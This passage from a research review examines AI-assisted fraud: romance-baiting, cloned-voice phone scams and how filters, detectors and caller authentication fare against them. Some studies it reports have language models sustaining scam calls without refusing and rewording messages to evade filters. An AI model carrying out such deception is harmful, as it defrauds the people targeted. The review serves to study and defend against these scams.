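The paper's abstract reports a 0.0% detection rate for romance-baiting, even though OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 dialogues. The team read the flagged messages and judged every flag to be a mistake rather than a detected scam. In one case, the filter classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

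Each message in these dialogues is innocent on its own. People who like each other also ask about work, remember what the other person said yesterday and talk about the future. The warning sign is that a stranger quickly becomes intimate and then brings up an investment. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot detect that pattern, and these dialogues ended before anyone asked for money.

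OpenAI's filter and Perspective mainly look for abuse rather than fraud, and they missed every tax scam as well, so their failure here shows little about whether romance-baiting is hard to detect. Llama Guard is a better test, because its categories include non-violent crime and it caught nearly all the tax scams. It missed the romance scams because they contained none of the threats or demands that had given the tax scams away.

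A classifier built for scams could do better, especially if it read whole conversations, as Gressel and colleagues recommend. It would also need a harder test, because the ordinary chats in this comparison were not courtships. A detector that reacts to sudden intimacy might flag many couples who have just met online.

### Why scammers turn people away

Scammers have a detection problem too, because they can't tell in advance who will pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why so many emails offering a share of a corrupt official's millions mention Nigeria. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country had become a byword for this fraud and scammers could easily have named another.

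Suppose a scammer can reach *N* people. A share *d* of them are viable, meaning that they would eventually pay. The scammer ends up talking to a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of everyone else. Each viable person brings in a gain *G* after costs, and each conversation with anyone else wastes an amount *C*. The scammer's profit is

*N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*].

Here *t* and *f* are the scammer's own recall and false positive rate. A scammer who talks to everybody has *t* = *f* = 1, and makes money only if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). This is the earlier break-even rule, written slightly differently because Herley's *G* is the gain after subtracting the cost of the conversation.

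Most of a scammer's work begins when somebody replies, so the wording of the first email determines whom the scammer will spend time on. Suppose the email goes to a million people, of whom 100 are viable victims who would each bring in $2,000. A plausible story draws replies from 80 of those 100 and 1% of everyone else, while an absurd one draws replies from 30 of them and 0.05% of everyone else.

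| Opening story | Victims | Wasted conversations | Profit if each wasted conversation costs $20 | Profit if each costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 9,999 | −$39,980 | $150,001 |
| Absurd | 30 | 500 | $50,000 | $59,500 |

At $20 a conversation, the plausible story loses money because nearly 10,000 people reply and later back out. The absurd story catches 50 fewer victims but makes a profit because it puts off almost all the sceptics. At $1 a conversation, the sceptics cost so little that the plausible story is much more profitable, and switching to it raises the number of victims from 30 to 80. With these figures, the plausible story earns the scammer more once a wasted conversation costs less than about $10.50.

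If a conversation costs a scammer $20, it is worth having only with people who have at least about a 1 in 100 chance of paying, but at $1 a 1 in 2,000 chance is enough. Cheaper conversations therefore expose people who used to be too sceptical to be worth targeting.

Herley also showed that scammers do badly when viable targets are rare. In one of the paper's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can tell whether a person is viable 90% of the time. If the viable share of the population falls tenfold, from one in ten to one in a hundred, the most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims, because the scammer also has to be choosier. Herley suggested exploiting this by adding decoys who reply but never pay, as bots that waste scammers' time now do. Decoys do less harm to scammers who also automate their side of the conversation.

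Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The absurd emails might come from inexperienced scammers who copy an old format and earn very little, while a few people with better stories make most of the money. That could well be true of the emails. But the romance-baiting interviews support Herley's broader idea, since the workers interviewed drop doubtful targets to save time. They do this by asking questions instead of telling an unbelievable story.

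### A prediction from 2023

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, used Herley's argument to predict how language models would change fraud. They argued that the main limit on scams was the labour of persuading the people who replied. If language models did that work, one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language. Subtler stories would also fool many more people than the Nigerian fortune stories had. They expected organised crime to stop needing forced labour and defenders to catch up eventually.

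The increase in scale has partly happened. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), an abridged Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

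Koorimannil used software built on American AI models. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies security threats and worked with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools used in the compounds. One translates more than 100 languages and includes a role-playing chatbot, which could help a worker pose as an expert in some trade. The other manages chats on 15 platforms, generates automatic replies and lets one scammer pass a target to another. It also produces reports on how the workers behave.

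Scam compounds still use forced labour. Supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks where Koorimannil worked, and satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. So far, AI seems to have made coerced workers more productive without removing the need for them.

Another case is closer to what Schneier and Raghavan had in mind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. The Polish magazine iMagazine reports in *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026) that the network had about three bots for every human worker. The bots started the conversations and kept many going at once. A person stepped in when a user became suspicious and wanted a video call, then handed the chat back to the bot. Anthropic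 cautions that it chose notable cases, not typical ones.

The cost barrier that insiders described may also be falling. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) estimated in *Cheap Date?* that medium-sized open models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres. A 90% cut would reduce the cost of the $20 conversation in the example above to $2, easily low enough to make the plausible story more profitable. The insiders were describing the cost of paying AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but a scammer can run an open model on rented or private computers.

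However, the estimate comes from a simulation. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each in an imitation of dating, social media and email sites. In 21 attempts, all by open models, the AI emailed a request for a bank transfer, at an average cost of about 20 cents. The result shows that some models can carry out the steps cheaply, but the researchers had programmed the simulated targets to comply, so it doesn't show what weeks of conversation with a hesitant person would cost or how often that person would pay.

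There is still no good evidence that AI has raised the share of targets who end up paying. If conversation now took almost no effort, scammers would have little reason to screen out people who were doubtful or slow to reply, but the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed were still doing so.

### The part that still needs people

Making conversations easier to produce does not bring in money by itself. Herley pointed out that few programs output cash, and that criminals with millions of stolen passwords still have to recruit people whose bank accounts can receive the proceeds. In romance-baiting, the insiders said syndicates trust only their most skilled staff with the sinker. That stage is short, but a mistake can waste weeks of work, and staff have to improvise when the victim resists. Someone also has to run the fake platform and launder the money.

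In the Myanmar division, about 40 people did this work or managed the operation. If AI replaced the other 260, the division could save most of its labour, but it could not take on ten times as many victims without more people to close the deals and more ways to move the money. Some of the 40 would have time to spare because they would no longer supervise workers. The division could also have the AI talk to everyone for weeks and pass on only the most committed targets. This screening would take little human labour, and the skilled staff would waste little time on people who back out.

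Paying those staff is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, cites US government figures of more than 70,000 romance scam reports and $1.47 billion in losses for 2025, or roughly $21,000 per report. A few hours of a skilled scammer's time costs little by comparison. Moving more money is harder, because each extra payment must go through accounts or cryptocurrency transfers that a bank or the police might stop.

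## Cloned voices on the telephone

Romance scammers work mostly by text, where a reply can take several minutes without seeming odd. Phone calls are harder to automate because the caller has to answer almost at once and sound like a person. Until recently, a human had to conduct each conversation. Software can now do this, and can imitate the voice of someone the victim knows.

### From a short recording to a phone call

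*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes three ways to produce artificial speech. Text-to-speech reads text aloud, voice conversion makes one speaker sound like another, and voice cloning reads any text aloud in a particular person's voice.

A cloning system has three main parts. The speaker encoder turns a recording of the person into a list of numbers that describes the voice. The acoustic model takes those numbers and a text, and predicts how the sound should change from moment to moment. The vocoder turns that prediction into audio. The acoustic model has learned from many other speakers how text becomes speech, so the recording only has to show how this voice differs from others, and a few seconds can be enough.

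Cloning is also cheap. In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant paid a magician $150 for the recording, and that the magician used a service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month.

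Some voices are harder to copy than others. Sun and colleagues explain that models trained to keep their average error low tend to produce speech that is closer to average. This may be why listeners in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) found clones of accented speakers less like the originals, but easier to understand.

The Biden call played the same message to everyone. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system the researchers built from services anyone can buy, which could hold a conversation. Speech recognition turned the other person's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and speech synthesis read it aloud. Each step added a delay, and in a quarter of calls the average wait for a reply was more than 2.1 seconds. The system also mistook pauses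 for the end of a turn, so it interrupted people who were spelling out a password.

Newer models take in speech and produce speech without converting it to text in between. The Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time* describes how public code can connect such a model to a phone line, so a system that once needed several components takes minutes to set up.

### What automated callers achieved

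Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from ViKing, one of which tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the details were fictitious. In total, 124 people (52%) gave the information away.

Warnings made the scam less successful but didn't stop it. Of the 60 people whom the researchers told only to act professionally, 46 gave the information away. Of another 60 who had heard that scammers had already targeted the company by phone, 20 did. A scam call cost about 39 cents, so each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on the warning. Success rates may be lower in real life, since the participants were protecting somebody else's invented secrets. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison.

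In a questionnaire afterwards, 82% said they had realised immediately or after a few exchanges that they were talking to an AI. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, because the researchers had just told them it was an AI. If the figure is right, at least 81 people both recognised an AI and gave the information away. Of the 116 who did not give it away, 48 had put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email, and the system then hung up.

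Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, tested whether language models could plan and sustain a whole scam call, using text only. Five raters scored 50 AI transcripts and 50 transcripts of real scam calls on a five-point scale. The AI transcripts scored slightly lower, at 3.4 against 3.6 for plausibility and 3.6 against 3.9 for persuasiveness. Three models, released between 2023 and early 2025, completed every step of the scam in 43% to 74% of runs, depending on the model and the story. The exact percentages deserve little weight because Badhe reports 20 runs for each combination of model and story, and 20 runs cannot produce a result such as 59%. The victims were simple scripted programs, so the test shows that the models could keep up the deception without refusing or losing track of the conversation, but not that it would work on people.

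Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026) reports the largest test with human listeners. In it, 4,100 American adults heard a recording or read a transcript of a call and said whether they would comply. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might. The most successful scam was a cloned-voice call from a sister in distress, with which 36.1% said they would or might comply. The odds of complying with it were 5.3 times those for a fake Mastercard call, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the Mastercard call.

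Those percentages include people who were unsure, and agreeing to something in a survey is much easier than sending money. The participants also didn't know the sister's voice and had to imagine the relationship. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the same study, reports that a human voice reading an appeal for donations reached 32.6%. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the survey measured, whether or not people thought the caller was human.

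The summary also estimates that a scammer paying American wages would lose $27 an hour on human callers, while three of the six voice models would make between $1 and $3 an hour and the others would lose money. American wages are a poor benchmark for an industry that often employs people in much poorer countries, or forces them to work. The system would cost about $16,000 to build, and the most profitable model would need 226 days of continuous calling on one line to earn that back. Software can make many calls at once, so with 100 lines it would take a little over two days, if the scammer could find enough numbers to call from and people to answer. But the profit per hour is so small that a slightly lower success rate could turn it into a loss.

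### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

A cloned voice can fail by sounding artificial or by sounding like somebody else. Barrington and colleagues tested for both problems with clones of 220 people. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the two voices belonged to the same person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about the voices of 100 public figures, using a newer cloning system.

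| Pair of recordings | Answered "same person": Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Answered "same person": Tang and Groh (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, both real | 100% | 69% |
| Same person, one real and one cloned | 83% | 59% |
| Two different people, both real | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners did worse even with real voices, probably because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. But the effect of cloning was similar in both studies, with listeners accepting a clone roughly 85% as often as they accepted a second genuine recording. Since real people often sound odd too, a victim who notices that a relative sounds slightly odd has only weak evidence of a scam.

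Most of these listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a parent knows a child's voice well. There is little evidence on familiar voices. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of one person's voice and that person's number as the caller ID. Interviews with the 14 participants suggested that the combination was highly persuasive, but the group is too small to show how often it would work.

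To test whether people can tell that a voice is artificial, Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people, who correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports similar results from earlier research, with many studies putting accuracy between 60% and 80%. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge in Barrington's test, but the audio was clean, and a phone line would probably hide some of the clues.

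Guessing right three times in five doesn't help much when clones are rare. If one call in a thousand used a clone, a listener with these error rates would wrongly suspect about 326 of the 999 real callers, and only about one suspicion in 540 would be correct.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human voices from AI ones. They heard the openings of scam calls, read by two men and two stock AI voices, and were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% is not the right standard for chance. A more useful result is that listeners called human voices artificial about as often as they called AI voices artificial. They took hesitations and filler words as signs of a human, but the scripts included the same "ums" for both.

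People's expectations also bias them towards answering "human" or "AI". In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human. In Heiding and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people were suspicious of everyone and recognised the human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. The researchers report 70.3% overall accuracy for voices, but 51% to 54% for AI voices when they group people by experience with AI, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, people who often used AI did no better than people who never did.

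Training people to recognize artificial voices has not helped much so far. Sun and colleagues cite a short course that made students less unsure and somewhat more accurate. But in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices without making their answers more accurate.

### How synthetic-speech detectors work

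Software can look for traces of synthetic speech that people miss, such as faint patterns left by the vocoder, unusually smooth pitch, or consonants that a human mouth would form slightly differently. Developers usually train a detector on thousands of clips labelled real or synthetic, and it learns to score new clips. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every clip that scores above it as synthetic.

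A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more synthetic clips. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate. Let *M*(*t*) be the share of synthetic clips that the detector misses at threshold *t*, and *F*(*t*) the share of real clips that it wrongly flags. As *t* rises, *M* goes up and *F* goes down. The equal error rate is their shared value at the threshold where

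*M*(*t*) = *F*(*t*).

An equal error rate of 5% means that the detector can catch 95% of synthetic clips while wrongly flagging 5% of real ones. If 1,000 of a million calls used a synthetic voice, the detector would catch 950 of them but also flag 49,950 real ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. A phone company would have to set a much stricter threshold to limit false alarms, and the equal error rate does not show how many clones the detector would still catch at that threshold.

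Detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. A detector learns the quirks of the systems that made its training clips, and a new voice generator may not have them. The training data can also cover few voices. WaveFake, a collection listed by Tang and Groh, has 105,000 clips but only two speakers. Phone calls make detection harder because a traditional line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the traces detectors look for. Compression distorts the remaining traces, and background noise can cover them.

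Results in ASVspoof, a series of public competitions for these detectors, depend heavily on the test conditions. In 2021, the best entry had an equal error rate of 1.3% on speech sent over phone and internet lines. On a second set, with more varied sources and the kinds of compression used for online media, the lowest rate was 15.6%. A detector can therefore work over a phone line if its developers prepare it for one, but unfamiliar material is harder to handle.

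*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (July 2026) suggests the same. It tested how well the descriptions of a voice produced by two speaker-recognition models separated clones of professional voice actors from the real thing. Using one model's descriptions gave the correct answer about 86% of the time, and using the other's about 73%. Even at 86%, a detector would wrongly flag roughly one real voice in seven. Removing sound above 7,000 hertz and compressing the clips as MP3s hardly changed the results, which were about 87% and 70%. But a traditional phone line carries sound only up to about half that frequency, and a detector designed for the purpose might do better on both kinds of audio.

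Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison in which several detectors mistook genuine voices for fakes more often than people did. Barrington and colleagues write that most detection tools analyse a recording after the call, whereas someone on the phone needs the answer during it.

Voice recognition systems, such as those banks use to identify customers, check whether two recordings come from the same speaker, and a good clone may pass. In Tang and Groh's tests, the four most accurate models had equal error rates below 2%, but the answer key treated a clone and the person it copied as the same speaker, so a model could score almost perfectly while accepting every clone.

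### Artificial voices in honest calls

Even a perfect detector of cloned voices could not reliably tell scam calls from legitimate ones. Many scammers speak in their own voices, and artificial voices have legitimate uses. Clinics and delivery companies use them to confirm appointments, and some people who have lost their own voice speak through a synthetic one. Researchers have also had an AI phone older people each week in the cloned voice of a relative or friend to ask how they were.

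Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 calls are scams, and 200 of the scams and 5,000 of the honest calls use an artificial voice. A detector that always tells real voices from artificial ones flags 5,200 calls. Only 200 of them are scams, so its precision as a scam detector is under 4%. It misses the other 800 scams, so its recall is 20%. Better voice analysis cannot improve either figure, because the detector already classifies every voice correctly.

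An artificial voice may still be a useful clue. Hiya, a company that sells call protection, found AI-generated audio in one in four calls it reviewed, and reports that those calls were more likely to be fraudulent. But it collected the calls on numbers it keeps to attract unwanted calls, so the one-in-four figure does not apply to ordinary phone traffic. The clue will become weaker as more honest businesses use artificial voices. A detector that analyzes what the caller says could in principle avoid both of the perfect detector's mistakes.

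Similarly, most participants in the ViKing study said they had noticed the artificial voice, but many still treated the request as genuine. People used to automated customer service have little reason to hang up just because a voice is artificial.

### Proof of who is calling

Scammers can fake the number on the screen, which is called spoofing. Caller authentication counters this by checking where the call comes from. It does not analyze the voice, so a better voice clone does not help a scammer pass the check.

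American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and the company at the other end verifies it. At the highest of the signature's three levels, the first company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. At the middle level, it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. At the lowest, it knows only where the call entered its network.

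The signature is only as reliable as the company that provides it. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest level even though they displayed someone else's number, and it later paid a $1 million penalty. Scammers can also rent their own numbers and have their calls signed correctly. Robocalls in the United States have declined by perhaps 25% to 50%, but it isn't clear how much of the decline is due to signatures, and the remaining robocallers have adapted to the system.

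Google's phone software has a verified financial calls feature that warns users when a scammer seems to be impersonating their bank. A newer feature, fake call detection, does the same for personal contacts. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) explains that when a contact calls, their phone also sends an encrypted confirmation over the internet. If the confirmation is missing, the receiving phone checks with the contact's phone whether it is making a call. If it isn't, the receiving phone warns the user to hang up.

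The second step should prevent many false alarms, because a lost confirmation alone does not trigger the warning. It also means the feature probably gives no warning if the contact's phone is off or has no connection. Google has published no error rates for the feature.

| Check | What it proves | Whom it covers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed caller identity | At the highest level, that a phone company vouches for the caller's right to use the number | Calls between phone companies that support it | Careless signing; older equipment that drops the signature; scammers with their own numbers |
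| Verified financial calls | Whether a call that appears to come from a bank really does | Android users whose bank takes part | Scammers who pose as anyone else, such as the police |
| Fake call detection | Whether a contact's own phone is making the call | People with Android 12 or later, if both they and the contact use Google's phone app | iPhones; calls through chat apps; unfamiliar numbers; stolen phones |

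These checks can stop scammers from displaying any number they choose. A scammer who can't fake the number of the victim's bank or daughter has to use another, which the victim may not answer and the phone company can shut down. In the earlier arithmetic, that raises the cost of each contact, however good the cloned voice is. But none of the checks proves that the caller is honest, and a romance scammer who calls from a properly registered number passes them all.

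A scammer can also explain away an unfamiliar number by claiming to have lost their phone. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* thought the only immediate defence was a family code word, which the scammer could not guess. Hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number also works on any phone, if the relative answers.

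## Filters that read messages

A phone company or an app can examine a text message before anyone reads it, although there is no voice to check. A filter can look at the words, who sent the message, and how many others went out with it. The sender and the number of messages become more useful as AI improves scammers' writing.

### Signals beyond the wording

| Signal | What can give a scam away | How much AI rewriting weakens it |
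|---|---|---|
| Wording | Mistakes, threats, phrases from earlier scams | A lot: software can correct mistakes and give each recipient a different text |
| Links | A web address from an earlier scam, or one that imitates a company's | Not at all: the scammer still needs a working address |
| Sender | A forged number, or one that belongs to a known scammer | Not at all |
| Volume | One number texting thousands of strangers | A little: matching copies is harder, but the number of messages is the same |
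| Recipients' reports | Complaints about a text, link or number | Partly: a report no longer identifies reworded copies, but it still identifies the link and the number |

LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, combines several of these. Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus Enhances AI-Based Spam Blocking* gives the example of a text about a card delivery, which the company's filter blocks if the sender's number is forged and the text comes from abroad. Banks send genuine texts about card deliveries, so the wording alone would be a poor reason to block one.

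Scammers already use AI to improve their wording. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, the lead author on a study of malicious emails said attackers mainly used AI to get past filters and remove mistakes. Barracuda, the security company that supplied the emails, adds in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that attackers seem to test different wordings to see which get through. But Barracuda had detected the emails in the study, so better writing had not been enough to hide them.

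British rules rely mostly on the other signals. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers* explains that mobile companies must block scammers' numbers, stop messages that contain known malicious links or phone numbers, and limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. Companies that carry bulk messages for businesses must check who their customers are. Like the early shutdown of a phone number in the first section's arithmetic, a volume limit spreads the cost of each number over fewer messages, however well AI writes them.

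Scammers replace links quickly, so a filter that relies on a list of known bad links misses many of them. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 31,288 web addresses from scam messages that people had posted on Reddit, and looked them up on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security products. VirusTotal had no analysis of 71% of the addresses, and no product had flagged 64% of the rest. At least one product had flagged the remaining addresses, about 10% of the total. Some of the others were ordinary addresses, such as links to WhatsApp, so 10% is not the share of malicious links that VirusTotal catches.

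### Language models and real scams

Many security products now use language models to judge the wording of messages. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,742 real messages. The messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, from Google image searches, and from paid participants asked for legitimate messages. Annotators labelled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 (29%) as uncertain, meaning that even an expert would need more than the text to decide, such as the sender's address or where a link led.

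The models chose among the same three labels. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, 65%, when given ten labelled examples. The best result without examples was 64%, from an OpenAI model that the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1. The table compares some of the results with those of an imaginary filter that labels everything a scam.

| Model and instructions | All labels correct | Scams labelled as scams | Clean messages labelled as clean |
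|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "scam" | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple instructions | 50% | 96% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a list of common scam signs | 57% | 92% | 42% |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo, simple instructions | 57% | 83% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo, with a list of common scam signs | 63% | 92% | 57% |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo, with safety ratings for links | 36% | 11% | 56% |
| ChatGPT 4o1, simple instructions | 64% | 92% | 58% |
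| ChatGPT 4o1, with a list of common scam signs | 63% | 93% | 55% |

With simple instructions, the small Llama model was barely more useful than the imaginary filter. It caught nearly every scam because it flagged nearly every message. ChatGPT 4o1 was better at recognising clean messages, but about a third of the messages it labelled as scams were clean or uncertain, even though almost half the messages in the collection were scams, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

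The instructions had large but unpredictable effects. A list of common scam signs made the small Llama model much better at recognising clean messages but ChatGPT 4o1 slightly worse. Safety ratings for links, which ought to help, cut ChatGPT 4 Turbo's recall from 83% to 11%. Anyone who deploys such a filter has to test each combination of model and instructions, and probably test it again whenever the model changes.

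Topcuoglu and colleagues also tried every combination of their models, and none beat the best single model. As the first section showed, a second detector can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. But the stronger models tended to agree with one another, so a second one could correct fewer of the first one's mistakes.

Lu and Butler found the opposite problem when they tested four models on 175,430 scam exchanges from Reddit. They asked each model whether the text looked like a scam, as an ordinary user might. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of legitimate messages. The exception was Mistral Fraud, a model trained specifically to detect fraud, which wrongly flagged 60.2% of legitimate messages.

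These studies probably disagree about false alarms partly because their legitimate messages were so different. Lu and Butler used conversations in which people chat about set topics. Few of those would look like a message from a bank, so a filter can fairly easily achieve a low false positive rate on them. Most of the legitimate messages in the other study were screenshots that the paid participants had submitted, and just under a fifth came from people who had found them suspicious enough to ask about. A filter's false positive rate in real use depends on how it treats genuine delivery notices and payment reminders, and neither collection contains these in their usual proportions.

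Even the 0.5% false-alarm rate would be too high for automatic blocking. If one message in a thousand were a scam, Llama 3.3 would catch 931 of the 1,000 scams in a million messages but wrongly flag about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct. Lu and Butler write that spam filters in use usually keep the rates of both false alarms and missed spam below 1%.

### Why wrong-number texts are so hard to classify

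Some scams are much easier to recognise than others. In the study by Topcuoglu and colleagues, ChatGPT 4o1 identified 120 of 121 fake parcel notices but only 67 of 92 shopping scams. In Lu and Butler's tests, the models also did well on fake parcel and road-toll notices, which often reuse the same script. The models most often misclassified "wrong number" messages, a common opening for romance-baiting.

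Suppose a stranger texts, "Hi Anna, are we still on for Friday?" Some people who send this have mistyped a number and others are scammers, but the words are identical. A filter that sees only the words must treat both groups alike, so its recall *r* equals its false positive rate *f* for these messages. Putting *r* = *f* into the earlier formula gives

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *r*) = *b*,

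where *b* is the share of these texts that are scams. The filter's alert therefore adds nothing to what was known before it read the message. If a tenth of such texts are scams, the filter can flag them all and be wrong nine times out of ten, or flag none and miss every scam. A better language model can't escape this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

The filter needs information beyond the opening message. A phone company may notice that the same number has asked 3,000 people about Friday. An app can also wait for more messages. The exchanges that Lu and Butler tested averaged about two messages, so a filter that saw only the opener would have had even less text to judge than their models did.

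Conversational scams also seem to be growing faster than scams that rely on a link. In Lu and Butler's collection of Reddit posts, reports of scams that seek a reply roughly doubled each year between 2020 and 2025, while reports of link scams grew by about 57% a year. Actual growth may have been different, because Reddit users choose what to post and unusual conversations probably attract more interest than routine parcel texts.

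Google and Meta have both responded by looking at more of the conversation. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, filters that act before a conversation starts work less well against scams that become dangerous partway through. Google Messages therefore uses a model on the phone to look for suspicious patterns in chats with unknown senders. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a newer version for some recent phones that uses Google's Gemini model to detect job scams and romance-baiting. Meta's Messenger can invite users to send recent messages from a new contact to an AI for review, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026).

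This should help with the romance-baiting dialogues that general moderation filters missed, since the warning sign in those was how the conversation developed. But neither company gives a recall or false positive rate for these features. The target may also already trust the scammer by the time the evidence is clear. If the scammer moves the chat to another app, the filter may have only the harmless beginning to analyze.

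### Familiar scams and new ones

Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, by training it further on 1,200 of their messages. It classified 59% of a test set correctly, better than several much larger models without this extra training. When a security company tried BERT on 59,991 of its own messages, the model's score fell to 39%. Llama 3.1 70B, which the team had not fine-tuned, scored 60% on the company's messages, almost the same as the 61% it scored with simple instructions on the original collection.

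This is probably because BERT had learned the features of one small set of scams, while Llama had been trained on far more text about banks, parcels, jobs and fraud. That general knowledge still applies when a scammer invents a new story. However, the test compared a small fine-tuned model with a large general one, so size may explain part of the difference. The two test sets also contained different proportions of scams. About 52% of the company's messages were scams, so a filter that labelled every message a scam would have beaten BERT and come within eight percentage points of Llama.

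Fine-tuning gave much better results in South Korea. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, fine-tuned several small models on police records, including about 14,000 transcripts of real scam calls. They compared these models with two commercial models that had no special training, using 1,426 legitimate conversations to count false alarms.

| Model | Legitimate conversations wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
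|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.0 | 351 | 24.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 38 | 2.7% |
| EEVE, fine-tuned | 4 | 0.3% |
| SOLAR, fine-tuned | 4 | 0.3% |

EEVE and SOLAR are small enough for police to run on their own servers, which keeps sensitive records away from outside companies. Both were right about 99% of the time overall. Two versions of Llama were less accurate, even after fine-tuning. The one with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, reached 86%, and the one with a billion reached 63%.

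Kim and colleagues also had the models sort scam text messages into seven types, such as fake job offers and messages that impersonate relatives. SOLAR got 99% right and GPT-4o 88%. GPT-4o misclassified all 50 examples of a type called "voice spam", perhaps because it had never learned how Korean police use the term. Sorting scams this way could help police decide what to do with a reported scam, but the test included no honest texts, so it doesn't show how well either model would separate them from scams.

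The Korean models were tested on material from the same sources as their training data, whereas BERT was tested on another organisation's messages. Both results fit the explanation that fine-tuning helps most with scams that resemble the training examples. The choice of non-scam examples probably matters just as much. Kim and colleagues included among theirs simulated calls from real police officers, which share many features with calls from police impersonators. Mistral Fraud, the model that flagged 60% of harmless chat, was trained on artificially generated fraud transcripts.

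Scammers can also alter a familiar scam to make it harder to detect. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written by language models, lists several ways to do this by rewording a message without changing its purpose. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) explains that even small changes to a text can stop a detector from recognising its words. It adds that researchers tend to build text-scam detectors for tidy messages in a single language, while many people's real messages are untidy or mix languages.

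Defenders can also use AI to rewrite messages when training their filters. *Scam Shield* (2025) describes a filter trained partly on scams reworded by a language model. This training prepares it for the kinds of rewording its developers thought of, but scammers can look for others. Four simpler models vote on each message, and a fine-tuned Llama model decides when the vote is unclear.

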